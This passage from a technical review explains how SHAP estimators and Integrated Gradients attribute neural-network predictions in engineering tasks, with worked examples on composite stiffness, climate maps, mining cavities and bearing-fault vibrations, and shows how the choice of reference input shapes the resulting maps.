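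Marginal filling avoids that error, but it feeds the network impossible inputs. In the two-pixel example it uses (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the material never contains. In a cross-section of a composite, fibres are compact discs. If half the pixels at random come from another specimen, the result is a scatter of fibre fragments and perforated discs. A quarter-second bearing recording treated in the same way would jump between two unrelated vibrations thousands of times, which no machine could do. Using one average image doesn't help, since the average of fibre and resin is a grey that represents neither. (Checkerboards like those of Abueidda and colleagues are an exception when each cell is a feature, because any mixture of two checkerboards is another possible checkerboard.)

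The network has never trained on such inputs. Partly for this reason, *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional Shapley values, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on one another. *InstaSHAP* (2025) similarly argues that baseline and marginal values overemphasise the algebra of the model at the expense of the statistics of the data. Chen and colleagues consider both versions useful, because marginal values show which features the model's function depends on, while conditional values show which features carry information about its output. Marginal values are better suited to testing for a shortcut, since the engineer wants to know which features the model depends on, but they partly reflect the network's behaviour on unrealistic images.

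Conditional filling is also difficult to carry out. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. The obvious approach is to average the predictions for the training images that match the known pixels, but after a few pixels the explained image is usually the only match left. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when no other example shares even one value with the input, the first feature in every ordering gets all the credit, so every feature ends up with the same score whatever the model computes. Another option is to train a second network to fill the gaps plausibly, but Chen and colleagues point out that it is hard to check such a network for every possible set of known pixels.

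Lundberg and Lee proved a uniqueness theorem for SHAP, but the theorem takes $v$ as given, so it doesn't determine which of these versions is right. Sundararajan and Najmi make this objection and also give a counterexample to the claim that the theorem doesn't need the symmetry axiom.

### Why exact calculation fails

A set of $M$ features has $2^M$ coalitions, and each needs at least one prediction. Ten features require 1,024 predictions. The 64 cells of an 8 by 8 checkerboard require about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which would take more than half a million years at a million predictions per second. Sampling random orderings of the features reduces the number of predictions, but Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that even one ordering of the pixels in a 100 by 100 image takes 10,000 runs of the network, far more than Integrated Gradients needs.

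Practical estimators either reduce the number of features or use the network's internal structure. Kernel SHAP and Partition SHAP need only the network's predictions and usually group pixels into regions. Deep SHAP and GradientSHAP work backwards through the network and return a score for every pixel.

### Kernel SHAP

A superpixel is a group of neighbouring pixels treated as one feature. Kernel SHAP works on superpixels as follows:

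1. Divide the image into $M$ superpixels.
2. Draw a random sample of coalitions, each a list of $M$ ones and zeros.
3. For each coalition, build an image in which the superpixels marked 1 keep their content and those marked 0 take the content of a background image. Run the network, and average the predictions over the background set.
4. Fit the linear formula $\phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$ to these averages, where $z_i$ is 1 if superpixel $i$ is present and 0 if not. Weight each coalition of $s$ superpixels by

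$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

5. Use the fitted coefficients $\phi_i$ as the attributions.

The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so $\phi_0$ must equal $v(\varnothing)$ and the attributions must add up to the total change in the prediction. For the two-pixel function with a reference of (0, 0), only two other coalitions remain, each with a weight of 1/2. Pixel 1 raises the prediction by 3 GPa on its own and pixel 2 by 1 GPa, but the coefficients must add up to 6 GPa. The best fit splits the remaining 2 GPa equally, giving attributions of 4 GPa for pixel 1 and 2 GPa for pixel 2. Lundberg and Lee proved that this regression recovers the Shapley values for any number of features if it includes every coalition.

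With 50 superpixels there are about 10<sup>15</sup> coalitions, so SHAP evaluates only a sample of them. Each sampled coalition requires one prediction per background image, so a map made with 2,000 coalitions and 100 background images takes 200,000 predictions. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples when they applied Kernel SHAP to a convolutional network for handwritten digits. Because the sampling is random, two runs with different seeds give somewhat different maps. Chen and colleagues compared the convergence of several sampling estimators on tree-based models. When they paired each coalition with its complement, Kernel SHAP converged fastest with 10 and with 79 features, but other estimators converged faster with 280.

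Taking more samples doesn't fix problems caused by the choice of regions. If a superpixel contains both a strut and the pore next to it, its single score cannot show how much each contributed. One remedy is to use regions that follow physical structures. Replacing a superpixel also creates new edges around its border, and because convolutional filters react to edges, part of the score may come from these new edges.

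### Partition SHAP

Partition SHAP, which is part of the widely used `shap` software library, replaces the flat list of superpixels with a hierarchy. For images it usually cuts the picture into two blocks, cuts each block in two, and continues down towards single pixels. The calculation starts at the top:

1. Run the network with neither block present, with each one alone and with both, and divide the credit between the two blocks as if they were two players.
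2. Cut one of the blocks in two and divide its credit between the parts. Do this once with the other block missing and once with it present, and average the results.
3. Continue with further blocks until the budget of network runs is spent.
4. Spread the credit of any block that is still whole evenly over its pixels.

The results are Owen values, which are similar to Shapley values but average only over orderings that keep the members of each block together. For a balanced hierarchy, the computation needed for exact values grows roughly with the square of the number of features instead of doubling with each added feature. Most users stop well before the exact calculation is complete, so parts of the map are uniform rectangles.

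The scores also depend on where the cuts fall. Suppose three struts carry a load in series and the prediction is $x_1x_2x_3$, which is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. When struts are added one at a time, the last one gets all the credit, so averaging over all six orderings gives each strut 1/3. If the first cut separates strut 3 from the other two, only the four orderings that keep struts 1 and 2 together count. Strut 3 comes last in two of them and gets 1/2, while the others get 1/4 each. An engineer might think this difference has a physical cause, though the three struts play identical roles.

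### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares what happens inside a network for two inputs. It combines Shapley values for the network's small components into scores for the whole:

1. Run a reference input and the real input through the network and record the value at every unit.
2. For each operation, work out how much of the change in its output belongs to each of its inputs, and divide that by the change in the input. This ratio is the multiplier. For a ReLU it is simply the change in output over the change in input. For a pooling window it comes from the Shapley values of the maximum, which Lundberg and Lee showed how to calculate quickly.
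3. Combine the multipliers from the output back to the pixels, as backpropagation does with derivatives.
4. Multiply each pixel's result by the change in that pixel.
5. Repeat for every background image and average the maps.

The saturating function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ shows the advantage over a plain gradient. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the input of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so its multiplier is 0.5. The two minus signs cancel, and the attribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Integrated Gradients gives the same answer but requires a series of gradients.

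The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of background images. *Explaining ML predictions with SHAP* (Basu, 2025), a tutorial that applies Deep SHAP to a convolutional network for smartphone motion signals, therefore limits the background to 20 samples for each of six activities.

Step 3 is the weak point because the chain rule is exact for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite changes. Correct values for the parts therefore don't guarantee correct values for the whole. Sundararajan and Najmi demonstrate this with the product $x_1x_2x_3$. If the network multiplies $x_1$ and $x_2$ first, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies $x_2$ and $x_3$ first, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The Shapley values for the whole function are 1/3 each. Deep SHAP therefore violates implementation invariance, because two networks with identical outputs can get different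 maps. Checking the sum would not detect the problem, since all three sets of scores add up to 1.

Chen and colleagues classify Deep SHAP as biased but free of sampling variance. With a fixed background set, repeated runs return the same map, but that map may be wrong. Enlarging the background set doesn't remove this error.

### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP, also known as expected gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over many reference inputs. Lahiry, Bayer and Villaescusa-Navarro (2025), in *Interpreting Cosmological Information from Neural Networks in the Hydrodynamic Universe*, express this as an expected value:

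$$\phi_i(x) = E_{x'}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big]$$

$\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$ is the Integrated Gradients attribution for one reference $x'$, and the average runs over the distribution of references. A program can estimate this average without completing an integral for each reference. It draws a reference and a value of α at random, computes the gradient at the blend of input and reference set by α, multiplies it by each pixel's change from the reference, and averages over many draws. Each draw requires one gradient computation, however many images the background set contains.

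A map computed from few draws is noisy. With reference (0, 0), the two-pixel function gives 3.04 and 1.02 GPa for a draw at α = 0.1 but 6.24 and 2.62 GPa for one at α = 0.9, and only the average over many draws settles at 4.33 and 1.67 GPa. The scores therefore add up to the right total only approximately. The blended images are also unrealistic. An image halfway between two cross-sections of a composite shows faint fibres from both specimens.

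As the number of draws grows, the scores approach the average of Integrated Gradients, not Shapley values, despite the method's name. The two-pixel example, again with the input (1, 1), shows the difference. The background set is (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only two specimens that occur.

| Method | Comparison | Pixel 1 (GPa) | Pixel 2 (GPa) | Sum (GPa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Reference (0, 0) | 4.33 | 1.67 | 6 |
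| Baseline Shapley | Reference (0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| GradientSHAP, many draws | Background set | 2.17 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Marginal Shapley | Background set | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Conditional Shapley | Background set | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

GradientSHAP averages Integrated Gradients over a set of reference images, just as marginal Shapley values average baseline Shapley values over them. For a network that is linear in its pixels, GradientSHAP and marginal Shapley values are equal, and each pixel's score is its weight times the pixel's value minus its average across the reference images.

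Lahiry and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP to a convolutional network that estimates cosmological parameters from 256 by 256 maps of matter. The attribution maps looked very similar, so they continued with Integrated Gradients alone, which was a reasonable way to save computing time. But such agreement isn't confirmation by a second method, because GradientSHAP repeats the Integrated Gradients calculation from different starting points, and any weakness of the straight path from starting point to input affects both.

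### What a paper has to report

Chen and colleagues count 24 algorithms for Shapley-based explanations, which differ in how they remove features and how they estimate Shapley values. "SHAP" therefore refers to a family of methods, and readers cannot reproduce a map or interpret its scores from the name alone.

In *Machine Learning of Vertical Fluxes by Unresolved Midlatitude Mesoscale Processes*, Ismaili, Jnglin Wills and Beucler (2026) take only a few sentences to report more fully how they explained a fully connected network for atmospheric fluxes. They name DeepExplainer, the `shap` library's implementation of Deep SHAP, and give the numbers of background samples (2,000) and explained samples (1,000). They repeated the calculation on ten random subsets to test its robustness. They also state that the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over the background samples.

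For a map from a convolutional network, a paper should report:

- the estimator, the software and its version, along with the trained network itself;
- the output explained, including its units and any rescaling, or for a classifier whether it is a probability or the raw score before conversion to one;
- the features, and for superpixels or blocks the method and settings that produced them;
- the replacement for missing features, whether a fixed image, a blurred copy or a background set, with the number of background images and how the researchers chose them, since the map depends on this choice;
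- the number of coalitions, network runs or draws, the random seed, and how much the scores vary between repeated runs;
- the sum of the scores next to the difference it should equal;
- any processing between the scores and the figure, such as taking absolute values, averaging over specimens or selecting part of the input. Basu's plots, for instance, use the scores for only the last of 64 time steps, a selection that appears in the published code.

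## How the choice of reference input changes the map

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both divide the difference between two predictions among the inputs. Their scores therefore explain why the network predicted this value rather than the value it predicts at the reference, and changing the reference changes what they explain. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that this is true even of the simplest models. In a linear model, each input contributes its weight times its value only when the reference is an input of all zeros.

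### One input, three references

Take the two-pixel stiffness function again,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 2.82 + 3x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1^2x_2$$

and let the input be (1, 0), a fibre pixel beside a pixel of matrix, the resin between the fibres. The network predicts 5.82 GPa. Integrated Gradients gives these scores for three common references:

| Reference | Prediction there (GPa) | Fibre pixel (GPa) | Matrix pixel (GPa) | Sum (GPa) |
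|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 2.82 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Mid-grey (0.5, 0.5) | 5.07 | 1.83 | −1.08 | 0.75 |
| White (1, 1) | 8.82 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The input is 3 GPa stiffer than the black reference, which is pure matrix, and the fibre pixel accounts for this difference. The input is 3 GPa softer than the white reference, which is solid fibre, and here the matrix pixel accounts for the difference. From the mid-grey reference, the fibre pixel rises by 0.5 at an average sensitivity of 3.67 GPa per unit, while the matrix pixel falls by 0.5 at an average sensitivity of 2.17 GPa per unit.

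All three maps describe the same network correctly and satisfy completeness, but one would show colour only on the fibre and another only on the matrix. Changing the method matters much less here. Baseline Shapley values equal the Integrated Gradients values for the black and white references, and are 1.88 and −1.13 GPa for the mid-grey reference.

### Why one phase can vanish from the map

The zeros in the table come from the factor $x_i - x'_i$, which is zero for any pixel that equals its reference value. At this input, the prediction still rises by 3 GPa per unit of brightness in the matrix pixel.

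In an image of a two-phase material, every pixel has one of two values. With a black reference, the phase with the value 0 can never receive credit, so by completeness the other phase receives the whole difference between the predictions for the image and the reference. If an image of a porous metal uses 0 for pores and 1 for metal, the map will colour only the metal, even if the network bases its prediction entirely on the size of the largest pore. An engineer therefore can't use the map to tell which phase the network relied on.

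With a zero reference, the way the images are coded determines which phase can't receive credit. In Abueidda and colleagues' checkerboards, stiff cells are coded as 0, so a zero reference would be an all-stiff sheet and only soft cells could receive credit. If the coding were reversed and the network made the same predictions, only stiff cells could receive credit. Mamalakis and colleagues, who exposed this weakness in one of their benchmarks, call methods that have it "ignorant to zero input".

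Like Integrated Gradients, baseline Shapley values and Deep SHAP with a single reference give a score of zero to any pixel that has the same value in the input and the reference. With a background set, marginal Shapley values and GradientSHAP force a pixel's score to zero only if the pixel has the same value in the input and every background image.

A reference of zeros also may not be a black image, because many programs rescale images before the network receives them. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) note in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* that if the program subtracts the training mean, a reference of zeros is the average image. If the program scales each input to run from 0 to 1, zero is the smallest value in the training data. Sometimes zero has a clear physical meaning. In the synthetic climate data that Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022) use in *Neural Network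 Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, the inputs are departures from the usual sea temperature, so zero represents normal conditions.

### Reference values in regression

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that contains no signal and for which the network's output is close to zero. A near-zero output isn't enough on its own, because someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until a classifier's score for "elephant" was zero, and a map that used this photograph as its reference would partly show the alteration. In object recognition, a black image usually meets both conditions. Mamalakis and colleagues think one uninformative reference should suffice for a classifier.

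A stiffness network has no such neutral point, because no specimen has zero stiffness. Even pure matrix has a stiffness of 2.82 GPa in the example. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) argues that users should therefore state a reference value as part of their question. For example, a user might ask why a model predicts an energy of 2,500 kilojoules per mole rather than 1,000. For a composite, the reference value could be the minimum stiffness in the specification or the stiffness of the current design.

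Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the effect with an auction in which two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the higher bid sets the price. Compared with a price of zero, both bidders deserve a large share of the credit, with Shapley values of 650 and 450. But if the seller has a base price of 1,000, only the 100 above it needs explaining, and the first bidder deserves all the credit.

Choosing a reference value for the output doesn't determine the reference input, because many inputs can have the same output. Suppose an engineer asks why the two-pixel specimen (1, 1) has a predicted stiffness of 8.82 GPa rather than 5.82 GPa. The references (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) both give 5.82 GPa, but the full 3 GPa difference is attributed to pixel 2 with (1, 0) and to pixel 1 with (0.5, 1).

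Letzgus and colleagues suggest averaging over a set of such references, which reduces this arbitrariness but requires more computation. They also describe an approach that needs less computation, which keeps the original reference and explains only the part of the output above the chosen value. In the example, the function to explain becomes $\max(0, f - 5.82)$. It stays at zero on the path from black to (1, 1) until α is about 0.63, so only the last part of the path contributes to the scores, which are 2.12 and 0.88 GPa. This approach works only when the chosen value lies between the output at the reference and the prediction, and the clipping can introduce a smaller bias of its own.

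Mamalakis and colleagues tested the choice of reference on a fully connected network that reads a map of one year's temperatures and estimates the global mean temperature without the year's random fluctuations. For the year 2022 in a climate simulation, the network predicted 15.4 °C. They explained this prediction with four references:

| Reference map | Prediction there (°C) | Sum of scores (°C) | Where the scores were largest |
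|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 | 15.4 | 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 | −0.3 | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

With a zero reference, the map explains why the planet is above freezing, mostly by highlighting the warm tropics and subtropics. This is correct but has little to do with warming. The Himalayas stand out against a nineteenth-century reference but not against zero. Similarly, a stiffness map with a black reference could explain why a specimen is stiffer than plain resin when an engineer wants to know why it is stiffer than the one tested yesterday.

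Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference. The researchers attributed this to the simple network and nearly linear task, so the agreement may not hold for a deep convolutional network. Still, any comparison of two methods needs to use the same reference for both, or the effect of the reference will look like a disagreement between the methods.

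### When the network has never seen the reference

The map of zeros appeared in neither the training data nor the test data of Mamalakis and colleagues. Their network returned a sensible value for it, but nothing in the training required that. Completeness holds whatever the network predicts at the reference, so it cannot reveal an error there. Suppose pure matrix has a stiffness of 2.82 GPa, but a network trained only on specimens with 40 to 60 per cent fibre predicts 0.82 GPa for it. The scores for every specimen will then add up to 2 GPa more than if the network had predicted the stiffness of pure matrix correctly.

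When the reference is a real material, the engineer can easily detect this error by running the network on the reference and comparing the result with a measured or simulated value. *WOMBAT* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of networks trained to detect patterns in molecules, justifies its zero reference with a similar check. All of its networks correctly predict that the all-zero input contains no pattern.

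A correct output at the reference does not show that the gradients between the reference and the input are reliable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a path from a zero reference may begin outside the range of the training data, where no training example has constrained the gradients. A realistic reference doesn't fully solve this, because Higgs and colleagues warn that the path between two realistic states can pass through unrealistic ones. This always happens with two-phase images, because the blended images along the path contain grey, which represents neither phase.

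A physically possible input can also be absent from the training data. An all-stiff checkerboard is a valid design, but a training set of random checkerboards will almost certainly not contain one.

### The options and what they cost

A reference of zeros is easy to make, and anyone can reproduce it if the paper states the scaling. It represents a real material, pure matrix, when the matrix has the value 0, but it does not correspond to any particular material in a microscope photograph, where resin is usually grey.

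When the reference is the mean of the training images, the scores explain how a specimen differs from the average one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes this reference as on or near the realistic data, though possibly atypical, but the mean of two-phase images is grey, which matches neither phase. The prediction for the mean image also differs from the mean prediction. If the training set consists of one specimen of pure matrix and one of solid fibre, the mean image is mid-grey and its prediction is 5.07 GPa, while the mean prediction is 5.82 GPa. An engineer who read the scores as departures from the average stiffness would be wrong by 0.75 GPa.

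A blurred copy of the input removes fine detail but keeps the local brightness, so it suits questions about edges and texture. It can stay closer to the training data than a blank image, although a blurred two-phase image again contains grey pixels. It is a poor choice for studying the amount of fibre, because blurring barely changes the average brightness or the apparent fibre fraction. The interior of a wide fibre also gets no credit, because blurring leaves its value unchanged. The engineer also has to choose the blur width.

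A background set avoids inventing a reference, since every image in it is a real specimen. For the input (1, 0) and a background of pure matrix and solid fibre, GradientSHAP gives the fibre pixel 1.5 GPa and the matrix pixel −1.5 GPa, so both phases now appear in the map. The scores add up to zero because the prediction for the input, 5.82 GPa, equals the average prediction for the background. But the fibre pixel's score is itself an average of 3 GPa against pure matrix and zero against solid fibre, and the map does not show that difference.

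*Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds* (2026), a study of stray signal in an astronomical camera, found that using more than 250 background samples took considerably more computation without making its SHAP values more reliable. That figure comes from a model whose input is a list of observing conditions, and a network that takes thousands of pixels as input may need a different number.

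The second drawback is that the composition of the set affects the scores. In a clinical study, *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022), raising the share of the rarer outcome in the background from 8.8 to 50 per cent changed the ranking of the variables, although the most and least important ones stayed much the same. Small samples can also miss rare cases. The rarest weather regime in the data of Ismaili and colleagues makes up 0.3 per cent of the samples, so they used enough random subsets to include every regime.

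The last option is a physical state that an engineer would naturally compare with. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) uses the heart's electrical signal at rest as its reference, because rest is a neutral state of the body. The equivalent for a bearing would be a recording of the same machine when healthy, running at the same speed and load. The scores would then show what separates the suspect recording from normal running.

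A healthy recording used as the reference must be available and must line up with the recording under study. Two recordings from a healthy machine differ at almost every instant if the shaft starts at a different angle in each, so $x_i - x'_i$ is large even where nothing is wrong. Averaging the maps over many healthy reference recordings makes the result depend less on any one alignment.

### How recent studies justify their choice

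*ShaTS* (2025), which explains alarms in industrial sensor data, uses a background of 500 training samples, of which 12.1 per cent are anomalous. The paper justifies this proportion as matching that of the full training data, so the background reflects how the system typically behaves. The scores therefore explain an alarm by comparison with a mixture that includes other faults. Explaining what separates a fault from healthy operation would require a background of only healthy samples.

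*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) instead selects background samples that closely resemble the anomaly, on the grounds that they preserve the context and the relations between features. This makes the comparison fairer, but it gives little credit to anything the anomaly and the background samples have in common, such as cold weather if they all come from cold weeks.

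Another approach is to use more than one reference. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of brain signals, ran Integrated Gradients once with a zero signal as the reference and once with random noise matching the training data's mean and variance. Conclusions that hold for both references depend less on an arbitrary choice.

A mining study shows how much an Integrated Gradients map can depend on a reference that the paper mentions only in passing. In *Deep Learning Volumetric Segmentation for Prediction of Cavity Geometry*, Zingaro, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three-dimensional convolutional networks to predict which rock a high-pressure water jet will remove in a uranium mine. The input is a grid of 64 by 64 by 64 blocks, with 11 quantities for each block, including rock quality, ore grade, pump power and distance from the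 pilot hole that guides the jet. The researchers averaged Integrated Gradients maps over 20 networks and told readers to interpret the scores relative to a reference of zeros, but gave no reason for choosing zeros.

The researchers scaled most of the quantities so that 0 was the smallest value in the training data, and they also used 0 for missing values. The all-zero reference therefore combines the poorest rock, the lowest ore grade and the weakest jetting in the data, and it places every block at about the minimum distance from the pilot hole. No real cavity could look like this, because the blocks cannot all lie beside the hole.

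Distance from the pilot hole received the largest scores, and Zingaro and colleagues conclude that it is the dominant input. The network may well depend on it heavily, since the jet works outwards from the hole. But the ranking also depends on the reference. Distance would have scored zero if the reference had kept the real distances and changed only the rock and the jetting.

Another input is 1 in blocks that belong to neighbouring cavities, which the mine has already backfilled with concrete, and 0 elsewhere. The paper reports that the scores for this input are confined to the backfilled region. The zero reference guarantees that, so it is not evidence that the network uses the backfill only locally. The signs of the scores within the region are still informative. The scores are strongly negative where the backfill meets the predicted cavity, which fits the concrete's greater resistance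 to the jet.

The same input would score zero everywhere for a cavity with no backfilled neighbours. The lack of neighbours still matters physically, because such cavities tend to be smaller when earlier excavation has not weakened the rock around them. They make up only about a tenth of the data. The worst test case was a cavity of this kind, for which the network predicted 4.4 times the true volume. A map with a zero reference could not show whether the missing backfill had affected the network's prediction. The reference would need to include backfilled neighbours to show this.

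## Expressing attributions in quantities engineers recognise

A map with a well-chosen reference can still be unreadable, because engineers rarely reason about single pixels or time steps. In the study by Decker and colleagues, a map of one quarter-second bearing recording contains 16,000 scores, one per measurement. An engineer examining a bearing looks for impacts that repeat at a particular rate, which no single measurement can show. The researchers plotted the scores for a fault that their convolutional network had correctly detected, and could hardly infer a pattern from them. Averaging over many recordings doesn't help, because the impacts come at different instants in each one. Flow researchers face the same difficulty on a larger scale, since a velocity field on a grid of 192 by 201 by 96 points, with three velocity components at each point, needs about 11 million scores.

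One remedy is to score physical regions, such as vortices or the signals from one pair of sensors. Another is to convert the input into a representation engineers already use for diagnosis and score its parts. Both make a map easier to read, but they also fix in advance what a score can refer to.

### The signature of a bearing fault

In a typical ball bearing the outer ring stays still while the inner ring turns with the shaft, and the balls roll between them. If the outer ring has a crack, every passing ball strikes it. In a companion study, Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Bearing Fault Detection with Vibration Concepts*, give the rate of these impacts, the ball-pass frequency of the outer ring (BPFO), as

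$$\mathrm{BPFO} = \frac{n}{2}\, f_r\left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\cos\alpha\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ is the number of shaft revolutions per second, $d$ and $D$ are the ball and bearing diameters, and $\alpha$ is the contact angle at which the balls press on the rings. In a bearing with nine balls, each one-fifth as wide as the bearing, and a contact angle of zero, the crack receives 3.6 impacts per revolution. That is 90 impacts per second at 1,500 revolutions per minute and 54 at 900.

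Each impact makes the surrounding machine parts ring briefly at a much higher frequency, often thousands of hertz. An ordinary spectrum of the recording mostly shows this ringing. Experts look instead at the envelope, the outline of the signal's amplitude, which jumps at every impact and decays before the next. The spectrum of the envelope has peaks at the BPFO and its multiples, here 90, 180, 270 hertz and so on. Some real faults don't produce clear peaks, which is one reason engineers have turned to neural networks.

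### Adding a translation layer

The networks in the bearing study take raw vibrations as input, so Decker and colleagues needed a way to score envelope frequencies without retraining. They used a pair of formulas that convert a recording to its envelope spectrum and back without loss. The Hilbert transform $\mathcal{H}$ shifts every frequency component of a signal by a quarter of a cycle. Combining the signal with its shifted copy separates the envelope $A$ from the phase $r$, which describes the position within each oscillation:

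$$A = |x + i\mathcal{H}(x)|, \qquad r = \arg\big(x + i\mathcal{H}(x)\big), \qquad x = A\cos(r)$$

The envelope spectrum $z$ is the Fourier transform of $A$. Reversing the steps gives a new function that takes the spectrum as its input and returns the network's usual prediction:

$$\tilde{f}(z; r) = f\big(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(z)\cos(r)\big)$$

Holding the phase at its recorded value makes the conversion from $z$ to $x$ linear, so the conversion acts as an extra layer with fixed weights in front of the trained network. The network's weights and predictions do not change, and Integrated Gradients or SHAP can now assign a score to each envelope frequency. With Integrated Gradients and a reference of zero, the new scores have the same total as the old ones, because both maps are computed from the same recording and the same silent reference.

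The drawback is that the phase gets no score, although it contains most of the information about the ringing frequency. Methods that switch components off still produce impossible inputs, because an envelope rebuilt from an altered spectrum can be negative, which a real envelope never is.

### Two scores for alignment

With a score per frequency, the researchers could measure how far a network's evidence agrees with an expert's. They counted the BPFO and ten of its multiples as informative, with a tolerance of 2 per cent because real bearings deviate from the formula. If $I$ is the set of informative frequencies and $\phi_i$ is the attribution to frequency $i$, the informative attribution share is

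$$\mathrm{IAS} = \frac{\sum_{i \in I} |\phi_i|}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

and the informative signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, is

$$\mathrm{ISNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_{i \in I}\phi_i^2}{\sum_{i \notin I}\phi_i^2}$$

If two informative frequencies have scores of 3 and 1, and four others have scores of 1 each, the IAS is 4/8, or 0.5, and the ISNR is 10 log₁₀(10/4), or about 4 decibels. The ISNR squares the scores, which gives large ones more weight, so faint noise spread over thousands of frequencies affects it less.

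Both measures should be compared with the score expected by chance. In the example bearing at 1,500 revolutions per minute, the informative bands cover about 240 hertz of a spectrum that extends to 32,000 hertz. Attributions spread evenly over the spectrum would give an IAS below 1 per cent and an ISNR of about −21 decibels. The ISNR can therefore be negative even when the network relies considerably on the BPFO. Both measures also ignore the sign of the attributions, so a network that treats a peak at the BPFO as evidence against a fault could score as well as one that treats it as evidence for a fault.

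### Three networks on the Paderborn bearings

The recordings come from Paderborn University, which tested 6 undamaged bearings, 6 with artificial damage to the outer ring and 5 with real damage from accelerated lifetime tests. Decker and colleagues trained three networks on 10,950 recordings of healthy and artificially damaged bearings at 1,500 revolutions per minute. The three were a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a signal step by step and keeps a running memory. They also added a baseline rule as a rough substitute for an expert. It reports a fault when the BPFO and its multiples contain more than a certain share of the envelope's energy.

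They then tested all four on real faults at the training speed and on another 3,070 recordings of healthy and really damaged bearings at 900 revolutions per minute. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of faults found.

| Recordings and measure | Convolutional | Fully connected | LSTM | Baseline rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, precision | 0.992 | 0.980 | 0.995 | 0.949 |
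| Training data, recall | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.815 |
| Genuine faults, precision | 0.988 | 0.958 | 0.991 | 0.701 |
| Genuine faults, recall | 0.956 | 0.639 | 0.814 | 0.751 |
| New speed, precision | 0.994 | 0.487 | 0.996 | 0.657 |
| New speed, recall | 0.581 | 0.462 | 0.524 | 0.844 |

The three networks are almost indistinguishable on the training data, but their recall on genuine faults ranges from 0.639 to 0.956. The question is whether the attributions could have predicted this difference.

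The researchers computed alignment with four methods: Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, sampled Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's predictions for altered copies of the input. They used 200 training recordings that each network had classed as faults, and called a fault detectable if the baseline rule also found it. On detectable faults, the convolutional network had the highest alignment, followed by the LSTM and then the fully connected network. The networks' recall on genuine faults followed the same order. For one genuine fault, the convolutional network's map mainly showed the peak at the BPFO. The fully connected network missed that fault, and its map showed several unrelated peaks.

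This is stronger evidence than a map that looks right. The informative frequencies came from the geometry of the bearing, so nobody could adjust them to suit the map, and the comparison was with the networks' performance on a kind of damage absent from training. It is the best positive result for attribution maps among the engineering studies discussed here. But three networks can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings would match by chance one time in six. The networks also have different architectures, and all the recordings come from one test rig.

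All three networks had much higher alignment on detectable faults than on undetectable ones, from which the researchers conclude that the networks use other characteristics when the classic symptoms are missing. They may be right, but part of the gap follows from the definition. Detectable recordings have more energy at the BPFO, and Integrated Gradients with a zero reference multiplies the sensitivity to each frequency by the amount of signal there. Even a network with equal sensitivity to every frequency would show higher alignment on those recordings. (The paper names the software, Captum, but not the reference inputs.)

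### What happened at the new speed

At 900 revolutions per minute, alignment was rather low for every network, though significantly higher for the convolutional network and the LSTM than for the fully connected one. Precision at this speed was also higher for those two networks. Decker and colleagues take this as a sign that alignment also indicates robustness to new operating conditions.

The sample weakens that reading, because it again contained only recordings that each network had classed as faults. More than half of the fully connected network's alarms at this speed were false, so its sample probably included many healthy recordings, which have no impacts for a map to credit. Its low alignment may partly restate its low precision. For the convolutional network, the sample left out precisely the cases that matter most, the 42 per cent of faults that it missed. The baseline rule found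 more faults at this speed than any of the networks, at the cost of many false alarms. (It had some help, since the researchers chose its threshold separately for each dataset.)

High alignment at 1,500 revolutions per minute could not have ruled out a shortcut either. In the example bearing, a network tied to a fixed rate of 90 impacts per second would get the same alignment at that speed as one that had learned how the rate depends on shaft speed. Alignment would therefore have helped an engineer pick the best of these three networks, but not judge whether that network was good enough for another speed.

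### Where the envelope falls short

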